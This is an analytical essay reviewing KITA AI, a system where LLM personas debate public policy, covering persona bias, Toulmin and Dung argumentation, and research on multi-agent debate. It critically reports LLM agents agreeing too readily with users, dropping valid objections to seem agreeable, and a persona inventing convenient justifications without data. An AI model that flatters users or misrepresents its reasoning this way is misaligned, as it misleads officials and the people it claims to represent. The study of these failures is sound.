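KITA AI reports each side's reasons as well as its position, so a persona with the right opinion and the wrong reasons would still mislead. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an LLM can produce a plausible opinion without any stable set of beliefs behind it. They imagine a town hall where agents for coastal residents, rural residents and low-income renters discuss compulsory flood insurance. The agents all settle on a subsidy and talk about "equity" and "resilience", but none mentions that renters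 might lose their homes.

Li, Wu and their co-authors accept that people also make up reasons after the fact, but they think a person's made-up reasons still draw on memories and values that a patient interviewer could trace. How much this difference matters depends on what the agent is used for. The objection that a household cap ignores boats is a good one whoever makes it, but an agent's eloquence is not evidence that fishing crews are angry about the cap.

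A persona's reasons may also come from outsiders rather than from members of the group it represents. Outsiders often write the text that names a group, while members seldom label themselves when writing about their own lives. Wang and colleagues tested whether this affects LLMs by comparing the models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating them. They asked what it is like to have a given identity in the United States and made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures for each of four models. The LLM's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

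For example, when asked about immigration, one simulated person with impaired vision apologised for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". A blind voter is more likely to talk about border policy itself, though sighted people may imagine that blindness governs a blind person's view of it.

Factual research does not fully solve this problem. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied a system that draws on published accounts of life with Down syndrome, much as KITA AI's Contextualizer draws on web sources. Ten caregivers and professionals created personas, talked to them and judged the results. They found much of the content accurate, including the advice on visual schedules and checklists. But the personas were constantly cheerful, spoke in polished paragraphs and rarely mentioned a bad day.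 One caregiver agreed with a recommendation but said that a person with Down syndrome "would never say this".

The menus also introduced a stereotype, because the highest age a user could choose was 40. The underlying accounts covered people between 10 and 40, but caregivers took the limit to mean that the designers did not expect people with Down syndrome to live past that age. Wu and colleagues had also built an automatic stereotype detector. It did almost perfectly on its test sentences about Down syndrome, although GPT-4 had generated most of the examples from 30 originals, and the caregivers still found subtle cases that it missed. The caregivers' judgements are limited too, because no one with Down syndrome assessed the personas.

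### What has improved personas, and what has not

Some remedies are easy to apply. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names common in that group, and the answers often moved closer to those of real Black men and women, though not all the way. They also raised the temperature, which makes an LLM's word choice more random, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. In most of the models, detailed random personas widened the range of ideas at least as much as demographic labels did.

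A more ambitious approach starts from a real person. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviewed each of 746 people and then represented that person in a discussion about how to divide a budget. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most liked speaking for themselves even more, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking for themselves, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

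These are ratings of the process, and people can be satisfied with a representative who slightly misstates their views. Anthis and colleagues also found, in runs with simulated people, that an agent had more influence on the budget when it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. A fishing crew could therefore have less influence solely because its agent was told to be brief or cooperative.

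Invented life stories are a weaker substitute for interviews. They made no difference to average accuracy in the Korean study, and a story that an LLM writes about a group can contain only what the LLM already associates with that group. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people first organised and interpreted data from real users and an LLM then summarised the result. The personas made this way were more representative than those made without human input.

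Regional language models address a different weakness. AI Singapore, one of KITA AI's makers, develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for research on KITA AI through its programme for national LLMs, and funders in Canada and Britain supported it through an African languages programme. The makers are therefore well placed to try regional models. Other countries could develop similar models at moderate cost. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence concluded in November 2026 that developers can adapt open models with rented computers and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

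A model that handles Indonesian well should make better use of local news and misread fewer idioms, but it will not necessarily predict what Indonesian taxi drivers think. Jang and colleagues found the same mismatch between English-speaking US personas and US surveys, even though English has the most training text of any language. Training on survey answers addresses the problem more directly. Chen and colleagues cite work in which this improved predictions of how whole countries would answer, although the gains did not carry over well to new cases.

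Someone also has to check whether an adapted model is any better. The UN panel's brief, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, recommends writing test questions with native speakers so that a country can measure how well a system works in its own languages and circumstances. These tests do not fix a model, but they can stop a ministry from assuming that a system that works in English will also work in Javanese. For KITA AI, the questions would need to cover opinions and reasons as well as grammar, and the native speakers would need to include people such as taxi drivers or boat workers.

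### The groups KITA AI is likely to serve worst

KITA AI conditions its personas through prompts, the method behind most of the failures above. The United Nations University paper acknowledges that a simulated debate "carries the biases of the underlying models" even with explicit personas, and asks that experts interpret the agents' reasons instead of trusting them directly. Without accuracy figures, the size of KITA AI's errors is unknown, but its makers have described nothing in the Agent Builder that would prevent these failures. Giving every persona a value system may also push the personas towards caricature.

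The debate format also makes it hard to represent a divided group, and a better LLM would not fix this. If the taxi drivers have one seat, their agent argues one side, and no one speaks for the 40% who disagree. The official could give a divided group a second seat by taking one from another group, or run the debate several times to see whether the drivers' agent always takes the same side. The official would still need a survey to find out how the drivers are actually split.

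Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, suggest a reasonable standard for this sort of exploratory use. A simulation can supply ideas to investigate if its pattern holds across repeated runs, a reworded prompt and a change of model, and if outside evidence could prove it wrong. The last condition is essential because six different models all wrongly predicted that the Korean panel would stop the reactors.

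*The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs often have more trouble simulating marginalised groups, and that they distort personas whose traits rarely occur together. An example would be a deckhand who wants the fuel subsidy to end because he worries about the climate. Such a person may exist, but an LLM will tend to portray him as a typical deckhand or a typical environmentalist.

Language makes this worse, because AI models support only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, according to an earlier report by the UN panel that Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* describes. The panel's November brief found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that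 Indigenous languages and dialects are still largely invisible to AI developers.

Some people leave almost no text in any language. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate, now several years old, that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, and mention cultures that pass on knowledge by speech. An LLM speaking for such people has to rely on what journalists, officials and charities have written about them.

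In the fuel case, the model would probably represent the deckhands less accurately than the taxi drivers, who get more press coverage. If the deckhands speak a minority language and settle their disputes in person on the quay, their agent will still write fluently, but little of what it writes will have come from deckhands. An official can't detect this from the quality of the prose, because both agents will be equally articulate. It is better to check which sources in the transcript come from deckhands, and to treat the persona as a guess if none do.

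## How the debate is structured

The Debate Engine receives the official's scenario and the roster, and returns an argument graph, in which arrows show which arguments attack which others. Its makers want it to state disagreements openly, resolve the ones it can and describe the rest. If the agents simply talked, someone would have to read the whole conversation afterwards and decide who had answered whom, so the makers built a plugin that structures the debate from the start. The plugin splits each proposal into the parts of an argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in 1958, treats each round as a game with permitted moves, and uses the resulting graph to work out which proposals survive.

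These ideas are all older than LLMs, and the United Nations University paper gives only a few sentences to how it combines them.

### The parts of an argument

Toulmin wrote *The Uses of Argument* because he thought his fellow philosophers had come to treat formal logic as a universal science of good reasoning. He divided an argument into six parts, rather than the logician's premises and conclusion. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains the six parts using Toulmin's own example, which is about whether a man called Harry is a British subject. The last column of the table applies the same parts to proposal P, which replaces the fuel subsidy with cash transfers.

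| Part | What it does | Harry | Proposal P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the speaker must justify | Harry is a British subject | The government should replace the subsidy with cash |
| Data | Gives the facts behind the claim | Harry was born in Bermuda | Most subsidised fuel goes to households with vehicles |
| Warrant | Gives the general rule that leads from data to claim | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Help with living costs should go first to those who have least |
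| Backing | Shows why the rule holds | Nationality law | The country's law on poverty relief |
| Qualifier | Shows how strong the step is | Presumably | In most districts |
| Rebuttal | Names exceptions | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Some poor households cannot collect the cash |

People often leave the warrant unsaid, and in a policy dispute it may be the only thing they disagree about. A salaried worker's agent and a taxi driver's agent could both accept that most subsidized fuel goes to households with vehicles. The worker's agent concludes that the subsidy is wasteful, while the driver's agent concludes that it supports people who drive for a living. An official who can see that they share the data but differ on the warrant knows not to commission more research on who buys fuel, because it would not resolve the disagreement.

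Toulmin also compared warrants that look alike but need different backing. Zoological classification backs the warrant that a whale will be a mammal, law backs the warrant that a Bermudan will be a Briton, and statistics back the warrant that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. He concluded that the standards for a good argument vary by field. This suits KITA AI, because most of the differences between its personas' value systems should show up in the warrants and their backing, where a reader can find them.

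The rebuttal also helps separate facts that support a claim from facts that only remove an exception to it, a distinction Toulmin drew. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. Learning that his parents were not aliens only removes one reason to doubt it. Similarly, a post office where fishers can collect their cash answers one objection to P but is not a reason to adopt it.

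An LLM can fill in all six parts fluently even if it has made up the backing. The form makes weak arguments easier to find, since a reader can look up the law an agent cites, but it doesn't stop the agent from making them.

### Permitted moves

The rules of the debate come from research that Prakken (2006) reviewed in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*. In these dialogue systems, every utterance is a move in a game. A protocol specifies which moves a player may make at each point, and players use their own strategy to choose among them. Other rules determine what a move commits the speaker to and who wins.

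The usual moves are to claim something, ask why, give reasons, concede, retract and ask for an opinion. Most of these have typical replies. A player who hears a claim may ask why, claim the opposite or concede. A player who is asked why must give a reason or retract the claim.

Prakken's running example is a conversation about a car. Paul says his car is safe, and Olga asks why. He says it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but denies that it makes the car safe, because newspapers have reported airbags that expanded without cause. Paul admits that the newspapers said so but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga doesn't defend the newspapers but says that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul gives up.

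In Prakken's terms, Olga rebuts Paul's argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion, that the car is not safe. Paul undercuts hers by saying that her evidence does not support her conclusion, without disputing the conclusion itself. An official would want to know which kind of attack an agent has used, because an undercut proposal may need only better evidence.

The same moves can organise the fuel debate. One agent claims P, the fishing crew's agent asks why, and the first agent gives its data and warrant. The crew's agent might then concede that cash helps the families it reaches, but object that fishers without bank accounts would get nothing. The concession is worth recording because it shows that this agent does not oppose cash itself.

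KITA AI adds its own rule that an objection must quote the argument it attacks. This is a good rule because a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the transcript, and a reader can see at once what the objection is about.

These rules only partly fit KITA AI's purpose. Prakken's review covers persuasion, in which the parties try to resolve a difference of opinion and at most one side gives up. He distinguishes it from deliberation, which aims at a decision about what to do, and from negotiation, which aims at a deal between people whose interests conflict. A policy debate mixes all three. People may disagree about facts, such as whether fuel prices would rise before the first cash payment, and Prakken notes that deliberation can turn into persuasion over such questions. But a taxi driver who wants cheap fuel and a hotel cleaner who wants cash need not disagree about any fact.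 A bargain, such as a smaller cash payment and a special ration for licensed taxis, may serve them better. The makers don't list the moves their agents may make, so it is unclear whether an agent can offer a bargain.

An official can also easily read too much into a concession. In Prakken's account, a commitment is a position that a player has taken in public, which can differ from what the player believes. His example is a defendant who maintains his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. If the taxi driver's agent concedes a point, the official learns how the game went, but actual taxi drivers might never concede it.

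### Which arguments survive

After the agents have made their moves, the Debate Engine uses a method from Dung (1995) to decide which arguments stand. That paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, is an attempt at a mathematical account of the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best".

Dung starts with two people whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiations are impossible because the second's government does not recognise his. The second replies that neither government recognises the other. The first then says that the second's government is terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. If they stop there, the first speaker wins under Dung's theory, whether or not the accusation is true.

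Dung could leave that out because he treats an argument as a point on a map, with no internal structure. All that matters is which arguments attack which. He credits Toulmin with an excellent account of what arguments are made of, and then sets that question aside to ask which ones a rational person could accept. His main definitions are short:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
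- A set *defends* an argument if, for everything that attacks the argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. Dung's word for a defended argument is "acceptable".
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is as large as possible, meaning that no larger admissible set contains it.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

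One can find the grounded extension of a finite graph by starting with the empty set and repeatedly replacing the current set with the set of all arguments it defends, until the set stops changing.

Suppose that proposal P has drawn two objections. O1 is that fishers without bank accounts would get nothing, and O2 is that fuel prices would rise before the first payment arrived. Someone has answered O1 with reply R1, that the government could pay through post offices. The graph has three arrows:

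O1 → P, O2 → P, R1 → O1

The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. These are R1 and O2, which gives F(∅) = {R1, O2}. This set does not defend P, because R1 attacks O1 but no member attacks O2. It does not defend O1 either, because nothing attacks R1, which attacks O1. Applying F again therefore returns the same set, so the grounded extension is {R1, O2} and P is rejected.

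Now an agent adds reply R2, which attacks O2 on the grounds that the government could make the first payment before prices rise. Neither R1 nor R2 has an attacker, and together they defend P against both objections. The grounded extension is {R1, R2, P}, so P is accepted.

The last step adds proposal Q, the cap on subsidised litres. The government cannot adopt both proposals as they stand, so P and Q attack each other. The calculation again starts with {R1, R2}, but this time it stops there. To defend P, the set would need an argument that attacks Q, and only P does. Q is left out for the same reason. The grounded extension is {R1, R2}, which contains neither proposal.

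There are two preferred extensions, {R1, R2, P} and {R1, R2, Q}. Each is admissible because its proposal can defend itself by attacking the other. Dung's paper shows the same pattern in a puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. A cautious reasoner, who accepts only the grounded extension, draws no conclusion about Nixon, while a bolder one may take either side. In the official's case, both proposals are defensible and neither has won.

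Support does not affect the result of this test. If five of six personas support P and the sixth raises an objection that nobody answers, P is defeated. This suits a tool meant to protect minorities, because a majority cannot outvote a good objection, but it gives trivial objections the same power. An unanswered complaint that the payment leaflet has the wrong telephone number would defeat P just as O2 does.

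The proposal that survives may also differ from the one the official submitted. R1 and R2 change the plan without showing that the objections were mistaken, so the surviving proposal is P with payments made through post offices before prices rise. If the report records only that P survived and the ministry then carries out its original version, both objections apply in full. The changes can also bring new objections. R2 requires the government to pay out cash before it has saved anything on fuel, and an agent that gives most weight to the budget might attack R2 for this. If nobody replied, R2 would fall, O2 would stand again, and P would fall too.

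### An ambiguous sentence about consensus

The University's paper cites Dung but doesn't specify which semantics it uses (the grounded extension, the preferred extensions or one of several alternatives). Its only explanation of how the tool derives consensus is that "a proposal survives only if the contradictory arguments are aligned". "Aligned" isn't a term in Dung's theory, and the sentence has at least three plausible readings.

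Survival could require a proposal to be in the grounded extension, in which case neither proposal would survive in the graph with both. It could require a proposal to be in at least one preferred extension, in which case both would survive. Or it could require the agents who raised the objections to accept the replies, but the arrows do not show whether they do. The fishing crew's agent might think the nearest post office is too far away but have no turn left in which to object, and then P would survive on the graph without the agent's agreement.

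"Only if" creates another difficulty, because it means a proposal must meet the condition to survive but leaves open whether meeting it is enough.

The tool could also fail to return an answer if it looks for stable extensions, which Dung defines as conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. In the fuel case, the stable extensions are the same as the two preferred ones, but some graphs have none. For example, if P attacked Q, Q attacked a third rival proposal, and that proposal attacked P, with no other attacks, no set would qualify. Dung proved that every graph has at least one preferred extension, although it may be empty.

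Preferred extensions are the better choice for a tool that treats continuing disagreement as a result, because each one is a position someone could consistently hold, along with the replies that defend it. The grounded extension is also worth reporting because it contains the points that stand whichever side the official takes. Both are quick to calculate for a graph of this size. The plugin may already calculate them, but this isn't clear from the paper.

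### When silence counts as agreement

In KITA AI's debates, an objection is "conceded if left unanswered". Most of the systems Prakken reviewed are more lenient. They make conceding a separate move that a player has to choose, and many let players postpone a reply. In Prakken's example dialogue, Olga finds a better argument, so she never answers Paul's point that newspapers are unreliable. Under KITA AI's rule, she would have conceded it.

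In Prakken's own system, an unanswered move stands for the time being, but the other side can still answer it later. The closest precedent in his review for KITA AI's rule is Mackenzie's 1979 system, which is based on the principle that silence implies consent. In that system, a claim commits the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it. Prakken calls Mackenzie's commitment rules "quite nonstandard".

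The rule has a practical justification. Prakken points out that players in his system can avoid losing by challenging one premise after another indefinitely. An LLM can keep doing this without limit, so the debate needs some way to end. Among people, too, an advocate who ignores a serious objection often has no good answer to it.

But an LLM agent can be silent for reasons unrelated to the group it represents. The request to the model may fail. The agent may write a good reply but misquote its target, so the program discards it. In a long transcript, the model may miss an objection from an early round. Suppose R2 is lost in one of these ways while Q is in the debate. Nothing now attacks O2, so O2 defeats P, the only argument attacking Q. The grounded extension becomes {R1, O2, Q}. Q wins what would have been a tie, and the explanation in the report would be that P's side conceded the point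 about prices.

The last round causes a similar problem even when everything works. If a debate has a fixed number of rounds, nobody can answer an objection raised in the last one. Reserving that round for replies would only shift the advantage to the replies, which nobody could answer either. The paper doesn't describe how the plugin ends a debate or orders the speakers. An official can at least rerun the debate with the agents speaking in a different order and distrust any result that changes.

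It would also help to record "conceded" and "unanswered" as different outcomes, and to ask a silent agent directly whether it accepts the objection. However, an LLM asked for a reply will almost always produce one, and Dung's test does not distinguish a bad reply from a good one. If the fishers' island has no post office, R1 doesn't help them, but its arrow to O1 counts as much as any other, so the tool could report that P survives because of R1. Toulmin's form could help if the plugin applied it to replies as well as proposals, since R1 would then need data on where the post offices are.

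### One misread arrow

Even if every agent speaks in turn, the tool can misclassify what an agent has said. For example, the fishing crew's agent might quote R1 and add that post offices would work well, provided the government opens more of them on the islands. This is a friendly amendment. If the tool classifies it as an objection (C in the table), R1 falls and O1 stands again. P then falls and Q wins, although the agent was trying to make P work.

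A missing arrow can distort the result as much as an extra one. The engine builds its graph from the moves that agents make. If the agent behind Q quotes P and attacks it, while P's agent is busy answering objections and never quotes Q, the graph has an arrow only from Q to P, and Q wins because nobody attacked it.

| Change to the graph with P, Q, both objections and both replies | Grounded extension | Result |
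|---|---|---|
| None | {R1, R2} | Undecided |
| R2 is lost | {R1, O2, Q} | Q wins |
| The tool reads the amendment C as an attack on R1 | {C, R2, O1, Q} | Q wins |
| P's agent never attacks Q | {R1, R2, Q} | Q wins |
| An agent objects that Q's cap ignores boats (O3), and nobody answers | {R1, R2, O3, P} | P wins |

In the last row, O3 is a sound objection that decides the debate, and no error is involved. Without the fishing crew on the roster, the same debate could have ended in a tie.

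Deleting each arrow in the graph in turn and recalculating would show how fragile a result is. In the graph behind the tie, four of the six deletions break the tie, three in favour of Q and one in favour of P. P is more exposed because it depends on two replies, while Q faces no objection in this graph except P itself. A computer can run this check instantly without calling an LLM. The official would then have four arrows to read closely instead of a whole transcript, and each would be easy to check because objections must quote their targets. Deletion does not reveal missing arrows, such as O3, so the official would still have to think about what nobody said.

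### A human participant in ARGSBASE

In KITA AI, only the agents debate, whereas *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a system in which the user is one of three debaters. The other two are LLMs, Command R and Llama 3.3. A third LLM moderates, asks for clarification of vague terms and calls on the user at least once every three turns. A fourth LLM stays out of the conversation and updates a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and an argument map.

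ARGSBASE's map is much simpler than KITA AI's graph. An LLM reads the conversation and lists the main claims, each with the premises that support it. If the LLM misreads something, the list will contain an odd entry, which the user may notice because they have just taken part in the conversation. The same mistake in KITA AI can change which proposal wins, because KITA AI calculates which claims survive and ARGSBASE does not.

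ARGSBASE also offers some evidence that LLMs may not keep to the rules of a debate. At first, the moderator had trouble enforcing all the rules about turns, so Turkstra and colleagues moved some of them into ordinary code. The code prevents anyone from speaking twice in a row and lets the moderator choose the next speaker only if the user has spoken in the last three turns and each model in the last five. The models also did not reliably point out fallacies when instructed to, and tended instead to change the subject or stress a more relevant claim. KITA AI's makers would be wise to have a program, rather than an agent, decide whether a move is permitted.

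Twelve people recruited online tried ARGSBASE and filled in a questionnaire. All of them found it easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives, and 11 wanted to use such a system again. The study did not measure whether anyone reasoned better, nor did it compare ARGSBASE with an ordinary chatbot.

One participant noticed that the agents sometimes agreed too readily with the user. Turkstra and colleagues list this as a limitation of the system, along with the opposite problem of agents disagreeing superficially to look like opponents. They also found that long conversations could produce unexpected responses. Overly ready agreement would be a serious problem in a ministry. An official who joined the fuel debate could supply a reply that no model had produced, or explain that a remark about post offices was not meant as an attack. But if the official argued for P, the fishing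 crew's agent might drop O1 just to be agreeable, and the graph would show that the crew's side had given up the objection. It would be safer for the official to correct the arrows after the agents have finished, and then recalculate the result.

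## Disagreement as a result

A KITA AI debate about the fuel subsidy can end without ruling out either proposal P or proposal Q. The United Nations University paper describes this non-convergence as a "first-class explainable output", meaning it counts as a proper result rather than a failed run.

Suppose six agents have debated the subsidy. P has a majority if four of them prefer it. The agents have reached a compromise if all six would accept P plus a diesel allowance for boats, although each would have preferred something else. They have a consensus if all six think the same proposal is best, even if their reasons differ. The debate has failed to converge if no proposal is acceptable to all six. A debate can produce a majority without converging if four agents prefer P and the other two cannot accept P or any compromise, and a tool that reports only the majority omits the failure to converge.

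Researchers define consensus differently. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) uses "majority consensus" for cases where more than half of the agents agree and "unanimity consensus" for cases where all do. The same debate could therefore count as agreement in one study and disagreement in another.

### Facts, interests and values

The parties to the fuel debate may disagree about a fact, such as whether pump prices would rise before the first cash payment arrived. More debate helps here only if it brings in evidence. Two agents can argue for ten rounds about how fast the payment office works, but the official would learn more from the office's records of the last welfare reform.

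A conflict of interests, like the one between the taxi driver and the hotel cleaner, can remain when both sides accept the same facts. Further argument won't settle it, though a bargain might.

In a conflict of values, the parties differ over what the government should care about. One agent thinks it should help the poorest households first, and another thinks it owes future generations lower emissions. Debate can force each side to state its principle and apply it consistently, but may leave two reasonable positions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, a 2026 paper on pluralism in AI, points out that such disagreements are partly about "which facts matter and how". The agent for future generations and the taxi driver's agent could agree on a figure for emissions in 2060, while one considers it decisive and the other irrelevant.

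An official could classify a disagreement by asking each agent two hypothetical questions after the debate. The first is whether it would still oppose the proposal if the price forecast turned out to be wrong, and the second is whether it would still oppose it if its group received full compensation. An agent that drops its opposition in the first case has a factual objection, and one that drops it in the second is defending an interest. If an agent remains opposed in both cases, its objection probably rests on a value. The official would then know whether to commission a study, open a negotiation or make a political choice.

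### Debates that aim at one answer

Early research on debates between LLMs used questions with a right answer, so disagreement was a sign that at least one model had made a mistake. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had three copies of a ChatGPT model solve a problem separately, read one another's solutions and revise their own over two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, debate reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among copies that did not debate.

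The agents nearly always settled on one answer. Du and colleagues found them "agreeable", perhaps because developers train LLMs to follow instructions and please people. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to better answers. When the agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, they tended to drop the details on which they disagreed. This helps remove false dates, but in the fuel debate it could remove a true objection that only the fishing crew's agent had raised.

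Later work cast doubt on how much the debating itself contributes. Choi, Zhu and Li's *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared nine debate set-ups with a simple vote among five agents that never communicated. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks, the best debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Longer debates usually did worse than short ones.

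Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent holds a numerical weight for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 for answer A and 2 for answer B, so that it gives A with probability 3/5. It then hears an answer from an identical agent and adds 1 to the weight of whatever it hears. With probability 0.6 it hears A, and its belief in A rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it hears B, and its belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief after listening is

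0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Debate in this model does not move the agents towards the truth on average, but it can move them a long way in any single run, because each answer they hear makes the same answer more likely in the next round. If real agents behave like this, the end of one debate may depend on luck in its first round.

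In the model, agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a brilliant argument has the same effect as a poor one. This is surely too pessimistic, although it fits the benchmark results quite well. Choi and colleagues improved the debates by helping agents keep correct answers. There is no equivalent remedy for a policy debate with no correct answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues kept the agents and the discussion format the same and changed only the rule for reaching a decision. They gave three agents expert personas and tested four voting rules and three consensus rules. With Llama 3 8B, voting did better on reasoning tasks by an average of 13.2 percentage points, and consensus did better on knowledge tasks by 2.8. Voting's advantage on reasoning was 26.4 points for murder mysteries but only 0.2 for a set of multistep questions.

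Under approval voting, which lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes, 59% of their debates ended without a decision. The agents were so accommodating that they often approved every answer, which produced a tie. An official who saw only the tie would assume the agents disagreed, when none of them had objected to any answer.

KITA AI's makers say that these three studies treat divergence as something to resolve by majority vote. This is a little unfair to Du and colleagues, whose agents usually reached a common answer by revising their own, and to Kaesberg and colleagues, who tested unanimity. Still, all three studies aim to eliminate disagreement, which makes sense for arithmetic problems but much less for policy questions such as whether to keep a fuel subsidy.

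### Finding common ground among real people

The Habermas Machine is also designed to find agreement, but among human participants. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

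Groups of about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One LLM drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second LLM predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write a revised statement.

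Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time over those of human mediators, who had some training and the promise of a bonus. People's views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator.

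The United Nations University paper describes the Habermas Machine as aligning with "majoritarian human points of view". The evidence supports this only in part. Participants drifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and Tessler and colleagues estimated the weight of minority opinions at 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

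More than 60% of those groups still had someone on each side at the end, although the system was designed to find common ground. Tessler and colleagues add that a participant may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing all of its views. This kind of agreement is compatible with what KITA AI tries to report. The main difference is that Tessler's participants could reject a statement that misrepresented them, whereas a fishing crew never sees what its simulated representative has accepted.

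### Two panels on ventilators

ADEPT, a medical ethics system described in *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), is much closer to KITA AI. It also has personas debate a policy and reports a range of positions with their reasons. But Zohny chose the personas and policy options in advance, while KITA AI generates both.

In the test case, an English health authority expects 58 patients who need ventilators and has 32 machines. Six personas, all run on OpenAI's o3 model, gave opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four rules:

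- Under the *reassessment* rule, doctors treat the patients most likely to survive, check them every 48 hours and may move a ventilator from someone who is getting worse.
- The *lottery* rule ranks patients by prognosis and breaks ties with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health workers.
- The *no-withdrawal* rule lets patients keep their ventilators for as long as treatment can help them.
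- A fourth rule gives essential workers extra points. It received no votes.

Zohny ran the debate twice and replaced two of the six personas for the second run.

| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
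| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Not present |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Not present |
| Legal arbiter | Not present | Lottery |
| Deontologist | Not present | No withdrawal |

The lottery won by four votes to two both before and after the change of personas, but three of the four personas that took part in both debates switched their votes. A report that gave only the result would have hidden this. Zohny attributes the switches to the new arguments about law and duty. The legal arbiter, for example, said that no English authority supported taking a ventilator from one patient solely to give it to another.

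That may be right, but each panel met only once and LLM output varies between runs, so some votes might have been different if the same six personas had debated again. Zohny accepts that two debates are too few to show how consistent the outcomes are, and suggests that the lottery may have won both times because the underlying model favours options that sound fair.

An official should read the personas' reasons as well as their votes, because a persona like the consequentialist could supply a precise-looking calculation for either side. In the first debate, the consequentialist estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more people. In the second, it changed its mind and concluded that the lottery was better, after putting a value on lost public trust, lawsuits and harm to staff. It gave no data for these values, and Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient".

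### The case for reporting a split

The argument for KITA AI's approach starts from the premise that policy conflicts are often about values, so evidence alone cannot produce one right answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* traces this idea to the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls, and concludes that real conflicts of values should be visible in deliberation.

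But some positions that look like fixed values change when people discuss them. Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Before the discussions, an observer might have assumed that all three were fixed values. A tool that labels a conflict irreconcilable after a few rounds may therefore have stopped too early.

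The next premise is that a single recommendation hides who loses. "Adopt P" does not mention the fishers without bank accounts. But only poor recommendations have this fault, since a competent adviser can recommend P and add a page on the people it would harm. KITA AI could do the same. A report on a split can also mislead if it gives each side equal space, because a proposal that harms 200 households and helps two million will look evenly balanced.

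*Preserving Disagreement*, a 2026 study of simulated policy debates, goes further and treats convergence as a failure. This is too strict, because the official learns something useful if the taxi driver's agent and the fishing crew's agent both come to support a separate diesel allowance for boats.

The last premise, that decision-makers choose better when they can see the disagreement, is the weakest. KITA AI's makers offer no evidence for it, and a minister who already wants P can quote the persona that supports P, say that the ministry consulted a range of simulated stakeholders, and ignore the others. A report with a good argument for every option can justify whatever the minister already planned to do, whereas a minister who receives a single recommendation at least has to explain any departure from it.

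Publishing the whole report would make this harder, especially if the minister also had to respond in writing to the best objection to the chosen proposal. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, leaves the judgement to the public. It gives two personas the same evidence, has the second respond to the first, and summarises their exchange in a table. Residents who can read the table can more easily notice what an official has left out.

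### False agreement and false conflict

All of this assumes that the reported disagreement exists outside the computer. LLM agents can get this wrong in either direction.

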